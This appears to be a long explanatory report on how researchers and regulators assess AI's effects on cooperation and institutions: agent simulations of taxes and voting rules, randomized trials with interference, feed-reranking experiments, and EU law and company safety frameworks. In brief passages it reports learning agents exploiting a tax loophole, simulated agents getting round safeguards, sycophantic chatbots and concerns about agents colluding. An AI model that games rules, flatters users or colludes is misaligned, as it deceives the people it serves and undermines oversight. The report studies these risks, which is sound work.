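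Several teams said their agents had done much better in practice runs, which suggests that the teams had fitted the agents too closely to the published scenarios. Gemma 2 sometimes produced irrelevant text and is far weaker than current models, so the scores are a poor guide to how today's agents would perform. Even with a better model, the game master would still have to decide how a boss or a crowd reacts when the written rules don't settle it, so the outcome would depend partly on the assumptions about human behavior built into the software.

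### Learning to set taxes

Artificial societies can also test rules. For *The AI Economist* (2020), Zheng, Trott and colleagues built a small economy in which four agents with different skills gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. A planner program sets the tax rates for seven income brackets and shares the revenue equally. The agents learn by trial and error to earn more for less work. The planner learns to increase

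equality × productivity.

Productivity is total income. Equality is 1 minus the Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount.

Training the agents and the planner together is difficult because the agents must adapt to changing taxes while the planner adapts to their changing behaviour. Zheng and colleagues first trained the agents without taxes, then gradually raised the highest permitted rate from 10% to 100%.

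Compared with no taxes, the planner increased equality by 47% and reduced productivity by 11%, so the product of the two rose by about 31% (1.47 × 0.89 ≈ 1.31). It also did 16% better than a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which sets the tax rate at a given income as

τ = (1 − G)/(1 − G + α × e).

G is the weight that society gives to people above that income, α depends on how incomes are distributed, and e measures how strongly people's incomes respond to taxes. If G is 0.4, α is 2 and e is 0.3, the best rate is 50%, but it falls to 33% if e is 0.6. Economists find e hard to measure in a real economy. The planner doesn't need an estimate because it measures the agents' reactions directly, but whether its result applies to a real economy depends on whether real taxpayers would react the same way.

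Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) later found that the planner recovered the best tax in a simple economy where theory already gives the answer. This is good evidence that the learning method works, but not that the larger economy is realistic.

The agents also discovered that they could avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes. To see why this works, suppose the rate is 40% on the first 100 coins in each tax period and 20% on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 80 in total. If it earns 200 in one period and nothing in the other, it pays only 60. A government could learn from this even if the rest of the simulation were crude, because the loophole is in the tax schedule.

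Zheng and colleagues also had people play a version of the game for money. They removed trading because they couldn't make it easy enough to use, and divided the income thresholds by three because people produced less. One of the planner's schedules did about as well as Saez's formula on equality times productivity, and better than all its rivals on a measure that gave poorer players more weight. That schedule had also done roughly as well as the formula in simulation, so the experiment doesn't confirm the 16% advantage. People blocked each other's access to resources more often than the agents did, and sometimes trapped each other in corners.

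The researchers do not recommend the schedule for a real economy, and a follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), describes the work as a proof of concept. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of taxes depends on how the planner measures welfare and on the simulated people having no options outside the simulated economy. Real high earners, for example, could move abroad.

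### A rule put to the vote

Zheng and colleagues chose their planner's objective. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues instead trained a program to find a rule that people would vote for.

Their game had four players and ten rounds. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10. Players decided how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among them. The table shows how three standard rules would divide the fund if the players contributed 10 coins in total, leaving 16 to share.

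| Player | Coins received | Coins contributed | Equal shares | In proportion to coins contributed | In proportion to fraction contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest | 10 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 4.6 |
| Second | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6.4 | 9.1 |
| Third | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

If everyone gets an equal share, this is the same kind of contribution game as before, so players can gain by free-riding. Paying players in proportion to the coins they contribute removes that temptation but preserves the richest player's advantage. Paying them according to the fraction of their own coins they contribute helps poorer players, but when the researchers tried it, the richest player had little reason to give more.

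The researchers recorded people playing the game, then trained neural networks to imitate how those people contributed and voted. A reinforcement learning program searched for the rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players. The researchers tested the resulting rule on new people, added the new players' behaviour to the training data and repeated the process.

The resulting rule mostly paid players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. In the example, the third player would lose most of the 2.3 coins and so would have a strong reason to contribute more.

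New groups then played under two rules and voted on which to use for a final paid game.

| Rival rule | Votes for the AI's rule (%) |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 60.8 |
| In proportion to fraction contributed | 54.5 |
| AI rule trained on "rational" players | 57.2 |
| Payments set by trained human referees | 63.3 |

The simulations correctly predicted that the fraction rule would be the hardest of the three standard rules to beat. When coins were most unequal, the AI's rule got 47.4% of the votes against the fraction rule, too close to half to show a preference either way.

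The comparison with the other AI rule is the most useful for judging simulations. The researchers trained that rule on simulated players that learned to maximise their own earnings instead of imitating people. When players started with unequal amounts, the rule paid mainly the three poorer players, which looks like a good way to win a majority. But when real people played, the rich players soon stopped contributing and the group earned less. The rule failed because the researchers had trained it on the wrong kind of simulated player.

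Koster and colleagues could correct their simulation because they could keep recruiting people to play the same short game. A vote after twenty rounds with small stakes can't show whether a country would accept a similar tax. Majority voting also gives little protection to a minority that has no contributions to withhold, unlike the rich player in the game.

### Simulated people and their originals

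Researchers can use language models to simulate people without first recording how people behave in each new game. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes an early example, a simulated town where 25 agents spread news of a Valentine's Day party and formed new relationships. But agents can seem believable and still behave differently from real people.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) compared simulated people with the real people they represented. An AI voice interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking about their lives and views. They also completed surveys, played economic games for money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated the main measures. In the revised version of the study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Claude Opus 5.5 played each participant using different amounts of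 information. The table shows how often each method matched the participants' answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes.

| Method | Matching answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0 |
| Always choosing the most common answer | 59.3 |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4 |
| Simulation from interview | 69.4 |
| Simulation from interview and other survey answers | 72.8 |
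| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5 |

An earlier version of the study became known for a figure of 85%. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) explains that this means the agents matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did when asked again, not that the agents got 85% of the answers right. On the revised figures, interview-based agents reach about 87% by this measure (69.4/79.5). Always choosing the most common answer reaches 75%, so the interviews close about half the gap between that simple guess and people's own consistency.

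A simulation given only a person's demographics, such as age, sex and political views, did barely better than the simple guess. Many artificial societies use short descriptions of this kind.

The agents did worse on the games that matter most for cooperation, which included the Prisoner's Dilemma and a contribution game. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for agents based on demographics and 0.29 for those based on interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The agents also chose the most profitable option more often than people did, even when given more information about each person. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal what people value but not how they act on it when money or reputation is at stake.

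In the five experiments, even the simulation given the most information overestimated effects by a median factor of 4.9. It tended to predict larger effects where people showed larger ones, with a correlation of 0.92, though five experiments are too few to establish a general rule. In the experiment where people showed almost no effect, the demographic simulation produced a statistically significant one.

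Other validation studies have found useful but limited accuracy. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that a model small enough to run on a laptop correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. A prediction of no difference counted as half right, so a model that always predicted no difference would score 50%. These results are for survey answers, which people give alone, but an artificial society must also accurately simulate how people react to each other.

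Few researchers have properly checked whether simulated societies can predict the effects of AI. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies in which language models played interacting people, and only 12 relied mainly on comparisons with data from real people. Many instead used human or AI judges, or noted that the simulation reproduced a familiar pattern without measuring how closely. In one simulation of Reddit, agents followed others' likes and dislikes more strongly than people do.

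Results can also depend on details that should make no difference. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues had language models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as in the two traders' game. They gave GPT-5.2 the same character description in different formats, such as a paragraph or a table. Changing the format moved its cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points. The same change moved another model's rate by only 1 point, so researchers can't assume that a check on one model holds for another.

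### Where the imitation fails

Simulated people vary too little. Reviews cited in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) found that agents drift towards an "average persona" and usually vary less than people do. In Park and colleagues' study, the spread of the agents' answers was 70% of the spread among real people when the agents were based on demographics, and 87% when they were based on interviews and surveys.

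A simulation that makes people too similar can reverse a prediction even when it gets the average right. Suppose one of ten workers will strike alone, a second will join once one person is striking, a third once two are, and so on. The first worker walks out and all the others follow in turn. If a simulation instead gives all ten workers the average attitude, each waits for four or five others to strike. Nobody goes first, so the simulation predicts no strike.

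Adding more agents doesn't solve the problem. *S²-MAS* (2026) offers 500 million simulated characters. Using more characters reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a bias they all share, as would happen if one language model made every character a little too cautious.

Simulated people can also be too agreeable. Developers train most language models to be helpful and harmless, so a model may play an angry voter or a spiteful neighbour too politely. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) describes attempts to counteract this, but warns that agents may still act more rationally than people. GPT-4o often cooperated when it had nothing to gain, while the newer models in Payne's crisis games never made a concession. Because the error can go in either direction, researchers can't correct it by making every simulated person less agreeable.

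Another problem is that language models' training data includes descriptions of many famous experiments. A model that reproduces one of their results may have memorized it without being able to predict how people would behave in a new situation. Larooij and Törnberg raise the same concern about historical events. The five experiments in Park and colleagues' study had all been published, so memorization could have helped there too. But memorization is unlikely to explain every success. According to *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence*, GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with results from hundreds of comparisons, including some that came after its training data ended.

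A model's training data may contain nothing about a new institution. Nobody has written about life in a town where AI agents have negotiated the budget for ten years, because no such town exists. A model can combine what it has learned about budgets, towns and software, but people may develop habits that can't be predicted from those. In the driving experiments, people with autosteering stopped taking turns and didn't resume when it was switched off. A simulation based on how people drove before autosteering could easily have missed this.

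### Failures, rankings and probabilities

A single simulated run can reveal a possible failure. If agents get round a safeguard or find a tax loophole, the designers know their rules don't prevent it, and they can often confirm the problem by examining the rules. A simulation that goes well is weaker evidence that the rules work, because real people may try something that no simulated agent tried.

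Simulations can also help rank rules, since an error that affects every rule equally doesn't change their order. Koster and colleagues' simulations identified the strongest of the standard rules, and people's votes favoured the same one. But the rule trained on "rational" players shows that some errors favour one rule over another. A ranking deserves more trust if it stays the same when researchers change the model, the wording and the assumptions about what people want. Ye and colleagues argue that these checks should be lightest when researchers use a simulation only to suggest an idea to investigate, stricter when they use it to explain why something happens, and strictest when they use it to recommend a policy.

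Running a simulation many times cannot alone give the probability of an event in the real world. Suppose a simulated online community collapses in 30 runs out of 100. That 30% describes the simulation, and it might become 5% if the researchers put the same character descriptions into tables. To turn it into a forecast, they would need to know how often real communities collapsed after similar simulations gave similar figures. Weather forecasters can check their predictions against the weather every day, but researchers who simulate new institutions have almost no record of real outcomes to compare with theirs.

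## What can trials with people show before release?

Trials with real people let researchers observe how people behave instead of guessing. Researchers usually run a randomised trial, in which they choose at random which participants get a new tool and then compare them with the rest. Because chance alone decides who is in each group, a large difference in their results is probably due to the tool. This works well for most drugs, because one patient's recovery rarely depends on who else took the drug. The comparison can mislead when participants compete or cooperate.

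### A hundred applicants for ten jobs

Suppose 100 people apply for 10 jobs, and a trial gives 50 of them an AI tool that improves their applications. The 50 users win 8 of the jobs and the others win 2, so the success rates are 16% and 4%. The tool's maker could truthfully advertise that users were four times as likely to be hired. But if all 100 applicants get the tool, there are still only 10 jobs, so the success rate is 10%, the same as before the tool existed.

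The comparison went wrong because it assumed that giving the tool to one person doesn't affect anyone else's result. Here the users gained jobs at the expense of the people the trial compared them with, an effect statisticians call interference.

Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, separates two questions that trials often confuse. Let Y be a person's result. The effect of a local intervention is the average of

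Y(only this person has the tool) − Y(nobody has it),

and the effect of a global intervention is the average of

Y(everybody has the tool) − Y(nobody has it).

If users are always four times as likely to be hired as non-users, a lone user among the 100 applicants has a 39% chance of a job. The local effect is therefore 29 percentage points, while the global effect is zero. A job seeker deciding whether to buy the tool needs to know the local effect, while a government deciding whether to subsidise it for everyone needs to know the global effect.

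Even a large trial may not show whether its participants gained by taking jobs from other people. van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, studied 480,948 people who joined an online job market in the summer of 2021. Half were offered software that corrected their spelling, grammar and style, and this raised their chance of being hired by 8%. The researchers acknowledge that they "cannot speak to crowd-out effects". They expect these effects to be small among the newcomers in the trial, because newcomers mostly compete with established workers, but in that case some of the newcomers may have been hired in place of those workers.

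Interference can also be indirect. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports trials at an online retailer, one of which covered almost 4.8 million shoppers. If AI changes what some shoppers buy, it may change the search results that others see. The paper argues that such spillovers were limited, partly because most of the trials were short. But short trials also give sellers little time to respond to the AI.

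### Randomising towns instead of people

One remedy is to assign whole groups at random. Felton describes a trial in which every student in some schools gives up social media while students in other schools keep using it as before. This captures effects that a trial on individual students would miss, such as being left out because all their friends are online. He suggests that the same design could help researchers study widespread access to generative AI. The design works only if the groups have little effect on each other, so it would fail if the groups were towns whose residents competed for the same remote jobs.

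Researchers can also vary the share of people who get the tool. The table shows this for the job example, where each town has 100 applicants and 10 jobs.

| Applicants with the tool (%) | Users hired (%) | Non-users hired (%) | All applicants hired (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10.0 | 10 |
| 25 | 22.9 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 50 | 16.0 | 4.0 | 10 |
| 75 | 12.3 | 3.1 | 10 |
| 100 | 10.0 | – | 10 |

Users do better than non-users in every town that has both. Researchers can see the harm only by comparing non-users in different towns. The numbers in the last column would rise if the tool created jobs, for example by making hiring cheaper.

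Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, used this design to study job counselling for young graduates in France. They randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%) of eligible job seekers to be offered counselling. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such trials, summarises the results in its 2013 briefing *Job Placement and Displacement*. After eight months, people offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have long-term work than others in the same place. But those others were 2.1 points less likely to have it than job seekers in places without the programme, so the net gain was only about 0.4 points. In the most competitive markets, people without counselling were 7.7 points behind job seekers in places without the programme. After a year, people offered counselling no longer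 had an advantage over others in the same place.

An ordinary trial would have detected the 2.5-point gain but not the loss. The figures show that the problem in the job example can be nearly as bad in real life, but they don't predict what an AI tool would do, because the counsellors were human and only 35% of those offered counselling enrolled.

Group trials need many more people, because people in the same town tend to have similar results. To detect a difference of d standard deviations reliably, an ordinary trial needs roughly 16/d² people on each side, or 1,600 if d is 0.1. A trial that assigns whole towns has to multiply this by

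1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of participants per town and ρ is the correlation between the results of two people in the same town. With 200 participants per town and a correlation of only 0.02, the multiplier is about 5. The trial then needs 8,000 people in 40 towns on each side. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) finds that the best design depends on the kind of interference, and that assigning whole groups is not always best.

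A company can make a cheaper comparison by staging its release. Suppose it launches an assistant in one region in January and in a similar region in July. By June, the share of residents who say they trust their neighbours has risen from 50% to 53% in the first region and from 50% to 52% in the second. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 1 percentage point. This assumes that trust would have changed equally in both regions without the assistant, which is more believable if a lottery decided which region went first. The study of eBay's translation system made a similar comparison between countries.

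A marketplace could instead switch a tool on for everyone one week and off the next. That works for effects that disappear quickly, but not for habits. In the driving experiment, people who had stopped taking turns didn't start again once autosteering was off, so the "off" weeks would have looked like the "on" weeks.

*Evaluating Local Policies in Centralized Markets* (2025) shows that when researchers have only one market and nothing to compare it with, they can use the market's rules to trace how a change for some participants affects the rest. For example, if a school system matches pupils by deferred acceptance, researchers can calculate how new applications would change each school's admission cutoff. This is harder in an ordinary job market, which has no written matching rule.

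### Changing the feed from outside

Researchers outside a social media company can test a new ranking of posts before the company adopts it. Participants install a browser extension that rearranges their feed before it appears on the screen. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) points out that outsiders have limited access to the posts the platform could have shown, so they have fewer to choose from.

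Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used this method to study affective polarization, or hostility between supporters of opposing parties. The study appeared in *Science* in 2025. A language model checked political posts on X for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for political violence. In one experiment, the extension moved posts that showed at least four of these signs further down the feed. In the other, it added more such posts, taken from other participants' feeds. Altogether, 1,256 American users completed the ten-day study, and their feeds changed only in the last seven days.

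Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with people whose feeds stayed the same, those who saw less of the hostile content were 2.11 points warmer, and those who saw more of it were 2.48 points colder. The likely range for the first figure runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be very small. But feelings moved in opposite directions in the two experiments, as hypothesized, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The researchers took the final measurement a day after the experiment and don't know how long the effect lasted.

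Stray, Baker and colleagues ran a longer and larger trial in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026). They held a competition for new ranking methods, chose three entries and added two of their own. Two methods favoured constructive posts, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. The third chose political posts likely to appeal to both parties, the fourth showed posts that contradicted political stereotypes, and the fifth added reliable news. The trial had 9,386 participants, including a control group who kept their usual feeds. The rest saw altered feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 US election. In its call for entries, also titled *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), the Center for Human-Compatible AI said that recruiting and paying enough people to test a single method would cost about $50,000.

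Polarization fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across the five methods. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with a changed feed would be less polarized than one with an ordinary feed about 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% if the changes had no effect. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own side. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The trial found no effect on empathy for opponents, support for political violence, news knowledge or well-being.

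Platforms might accept such a change, since it had a small and mixed effect on how much time people spent on them. Use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook but rose by 0.32 on X. However, people reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the methods that added news or challenged stereotypes.

The extension was installed 17,095 times, but the final survey received only 3,739 responses. The researchers found no sign that dropout differed between the groups, which reduces the risk of bias but doesn't guarantee that those who stayed were typical. The extension also couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

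Both studies changed participants' feeds while their friends still saw their usual ones. Stray and colleagues say their design cannot estimate the effect of a platform changing everyone's feed. They expect that effect to be larger, since calmer users would share fewer hostile posts and writers would have more reason to be constructive. But writers could learn to phrase hostility politely enough to get past the software.

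### People and bots in small groups

Laboratory experiments avoid some of this difficulty because researchers can control a whole group. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had groups of three people and one bot play a contribution game for ten rounds. Each player received 100 tokens a round and got back only 37.5 for every 100 contributed. The bot gave everything, gave nothing or matched the group's average contribution in the previous round. The researchers told some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was AI.

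The label made no detectable difference to contributions, and a statistical test ruled out an effect of more than 5 tokens. People's contributions depended mainly on what they and their group had given in the previous round. Participants then played a single Prisoner's Dilemma, supposedly with someone from the group, to check whether cooperation carried over, and the label made no detectable difference there either.

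This seems to conflict with earlier experiments in pairs, where people often cooperated less with AI. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that the results differ because their players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell whether the AI was free-riding. People might behave differently in a workplace where everyone knows which reports the AI wrote.

The experiment also shows how hard it is to study groups. If one person left, the session ended for the whole group, and of the 310 people who started, 246 completed the contribution game. They formed only 82 groups, and people in the same group influenced each other, so the study provides less independent evidence than 246 people acting separately would. The bot followed a fixed rule and couldn't speak, so the result is better evidence about the effect of the word "AI" than about the effect of a modern AI agent.

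### Following users for weeks

Longer trials can detect changes that a single session would miss. The three-week trial of flattering chatbots described earlier found a small drop in satisfaction with real-world social contact. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to talk to Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play a game for three weeks. The comparison group helps separate the chatbot's effects from changes that would have happened anyway.

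Even a randomised trial can produce findings that are only correlations. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), people who saw a chatbot as a friend reported socialising slightly less with other people. But nobody assigned them to see it that way, and lonely people may be more likely to do so. The paper treats the link as a hypothesis for later studies to test.

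Workplace trials can be much larger. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes a six-month trial with 7,137 workers at 66 firms, half of whom received Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Some workers in the other half may have used ChatGPT, so the trial measured the effect of adding Copilot rather than the effect of having any AI.

Workers often used Copilot to summarise meetings, but *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) found no matching reduction in the time they spent in meetings. The paper suggests that people may have held more meetings because meetings had become more useful. Interference between workers could also explain the result, because a worker with Copilot may be unable to shorten a meeting if colleagues without it still need the full hour. Giving Copilot to whole teams would help show which explanation is right.

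### Consent and delay

Trials on whole communities raise a problem of consent. In the feed experiments, everyone whose feed changed had agreed to take part. But a town-wide trial of a hiring tool would affect even people who refused to use it, because they would compete with neighbours who used it. Researchers could ask an elected council for permission and agree in advance on results that would stop the trial. The council's permission isn't the same as individual consent, and a council might approve a trial that benefits most residents at the expense of a few.

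Institutions also change more slowly than users do. Stray and colleagues argue that six months was probably long enough for users to adjust, since people usually adapt to a new feed in about three months. But newspapers and politicians respond to what a whole platform rewards, and they had no reason to adapt to a trial with a few thousand people. Felton makes the same point about news outlets, which may publish more negative stories because these spread well on social media, so a reader who gives up social media will still see them.

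AI developers release new models faster than researchers can publish. The Copilot trial ended in October 2024, and its results appeared the following April. The call for entries to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge came out in January 2024, and the results appeared in March 2026. By then, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o, which one of the ranking methods used. Findings about a rule, such as showing people fewer hostile posts, should stay useful longer than findings about a particular model. A company could repeat a short version of a trial with each new model, but this would not reveal effects that take years to develop.

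### Which kinds of cooperation can trials measure?

Contributions to a shared pot are among the best-measured outcomes, because they cost participants money. Trust in other people is fairly easy to measure with standard survey questions, although people may say they trust strangers and still refuse to lend them anything. Researchers have measured willingness to compromise by how people's positions change after a discussion, and by the letters they write to the other side in a quarrel. Both are reasonable measures of what people intend, but participants rarely had to give up anything valuable.

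Feelings are a less direct measure of cooperation. A person can dislike the other party less and still refuse to work with its supporters. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found lower polarization but no detectable change in empathy. In a lecture on the project, Budak (2026), a member of the team, discussed the difficulty of constructing good outcome measures and the project's reliance on toxicity scores. These scores measure language, so they can miss a polite post that urges readers to break an agreement.

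Researchers have learned much less from trials about whether people keep agreements for years, whether newcomers can still earn a good reputation, and who outside the group is harmed by its cooperation. In a trial of an AI mediator for disputes between neighbours, researchers could easily count how many people signed an agreement in the first month. They would have to return two years later to learn whether the mediator had strengthened the neighbourhood, by checking how many agreements had held and whether the neighbours could settle a new dispute without it.

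## Who must assess effects on institutions, and by what standard?

If it takes two years to learn how an AI mediator affects one neighbourhood, thousands of others may depend on it by then. David Collingridge called this problem the dilemma of control in *The social control of technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its social effects. By the time they see the effects, society relies on the technology so much that changing it is slow and expensive.

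Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies and policies that they could easily correct after a mistake, because he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. A company can withdraw an AI model in an afternoon, but this may not restore what the model replaced, such as the habit of taking turns that drivers lost with autosteering. Somebody therefore still needs to look for such harm before release, even if they will miss some of it.

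### Capability, human interaction and systemic impact

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides AI evaluation into three layers. The table applies them to a tool that writes job applications.

| Layer | What evaluators study | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The AI system and its output | Does it invent qualifications? |
| Human interaction | People who use the system or see its output | Do applicants notice its mistakes? |
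| Systemic impact | Society, the economy and the environment | Can employers still tell who is skilled? |

A tool can do well in evaluations of capability and human interaction and still cause systemic harm. On Freelancer.com, as cover letters improved, employers could no longer use them to tell who would do good work, even if the letters contained nothing false.

Evaluators can work through the layers out of order. Before a system's release, they can estimate its systemic impact from forecasts or from the effects of similar technologies. But some effects are too small to notice in any one user and matter only when millions of people are affected.

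Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) collected every safety evaluation of generative AI they knew of up to October 2023. They reported that 85.6% of the evaluations dealt with capability, 9.1% with human interaction and 5.3% with systemic impact. The collection was not exhaustive, and it left out methods that nobody had yet applied to generative AI, but the imbalance is too large for a few missing studies to explain.

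### How much recent work looks at society?

Nobody seems to have repeated that count for 2025 or 2026. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) still relies on 2023 research when it describes systemic impacts as under-assessed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the science of evaluating AI's effects on society "emerging".

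*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence about developers. The researchers examined 186 reports that developers had published with new models, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They scored each from 0 to 3 for the detail it gave on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. This comparison favours the outsiders, because the researchers found many of the outsiders' studies by searching for these topics. But the search method can't explain why developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact also became less detailed over time.

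All seven topics concern the model itself or how its developer built it. Reuel and colleagues left out effects on trust, inequality and the concentration of authority because these depend on how people use a model, so their review can't show how many developers study effects on institutions. Many developers reported little even on topics within their control, so most probably haven't studied their models' effects on courts or job markets.

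*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) proposes testing how models affect people over sustained conversations. These tests belong mainly to the human interaction layer. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) calls for studies that follow many organisations over time. Researchers have also measured systemic effects directly, such as those on the freelance market and Stack Overflow, but only after the AI systems were in wide use.

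Even then, it can be hard to tell what AI caused, as with Stack Overflow's decline. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022) point out in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* that other technologies and social changes often have effects at the same time.

### What European law requires

Three duties in European Union law come close to requiring an assessment of effects on institutions. Two are in the AI Act of 2024, and the third is in Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms.

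| Duty | Who assesses | When | Which social effects count | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic-risk assessment (AI Act) | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Before release and throughout the model's life | Large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole | The provider must reduce the risk |
| Fundamental-rights impact assessment (AI Act, Article 27) | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some users in banking and insurance | Before first use, from December 2027 | Harm to the people and groups the system is likely to affect | The organisation must plan a response and notify a regulator, but the article doesn't itself ban the system |
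| Systemic-risk assessment (Digital Services Act, Article 34) | Very large online platforms and search engines | Every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on the risks | Illegal content, and harm to fundamental rights, public debate, elections, public security, health or children | The company must take reasonable measures to reduce the risk |

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) a voluntary way to meet the first duty. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), providers must look for systemic risks before each major decision, such as releasing a model or starting a large training run. These risks include harm to democratic processes. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre lists four categories that the code singles out: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation,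 loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Harmful manipulation is the closest of these to institutional harm.

Outside those categories, much depends on what the provider counts as a systemic risk. The Act ties the term to a model's "high-impact capabilities". A slow decline in people's willingness to apologise, caused by ordinary flattery, might not qualify. In comments on the code's first draft, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* warned that judging a model without its context would be a poor way to handle some risks. The final chapter says context matters, but it still applies to models, not to the products companies build with them.

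CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that if a risk is too high, the provider must reduce it and assess it again until it is acceptable. The provider also writes the criteria for what is acceptable. The European Commission can challenge the provider's judgement, and the Act as adopted in 2024 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

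The organisation that uses the system, such as a benefits office, must carry out the fundamental-rights assessment. The office has to describe how it will use the system, whom this could harm, how people will oversee it and how those affected can complain. It must consider claimants who might wrongly lose their benefits, but it doesn't have to consider whether its staff will still be able to judge a difficult claim after ten years of relying on AI.

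This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force a few days before that date and postponed the rules for most such systems to 2 December 2027. Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* says the amendments also give organisations more leeway in carrying out these assessments.

Article 34 addresses institutions most directly, because it requires platforms to consider elections and public debate. An independent auditor checks their compliance every year, but the company chooses and pays the auditor. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The duty applies only to services that the Commission has designated, which need at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it would not cover a small firm whose software advises every court in a country.

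### What companies check on their own

AI companies also publish frameworks that state which dangers they test for and how they will respond. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a template for these frameworks. It draws mainly on the EU code and is written for a developer that wants to prevent catastrophic risks.

Real frameworks from 2025 had a similar focus. OpenAI's April version tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It no longer tracked persuasion, and it left political misuse to the company's usage rules. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September. A company following these documents would look for someone using its model to attack an institution, but not for an institution decaying because its staff used the model as intended. Companies revise their frameworks often, so later versions may cover more.

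System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, are somewhat broader. Anthropic's cards from 2025, for example, included tests for sycophancy and political bias. These tests measure what a model writes, so they can't show whether its users become less willing to make up after a quarrel, or whether voters hear fewer points of view. The Singapore Consensus cites Anthropic's research on AI's effects on the labour market, but that research covers AI already in use and is not a condition for releasing a model.

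### Thresholds for groups of agents

Most of these assessments look at one model or one service at a time. In September 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation published a memo on governing groups of AI agents, based on a workshop it had held with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (2026) lists five areas for action:

- **Identify:** create standard agent IDs and registries of models, so that people can trace who is responsible.
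- **Evaluate:** test how agents behave with other agents, including whether they collude or come into conflict.
- **Monitor:** watch agents continuously, with automatic ways to contain a problem.
- **Report:** share incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- **Incentivise:** use liability, insurance and purchasing rules to reward responsible behaviour.

The memo's title mentions thresholds, but the foundation's summary gives no figures. Choosing them will be difficult because the usual measure, training compute, applies to a single model. The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but a million copies of a much smaller model could affect a market more than one copy of a model above that threshold.

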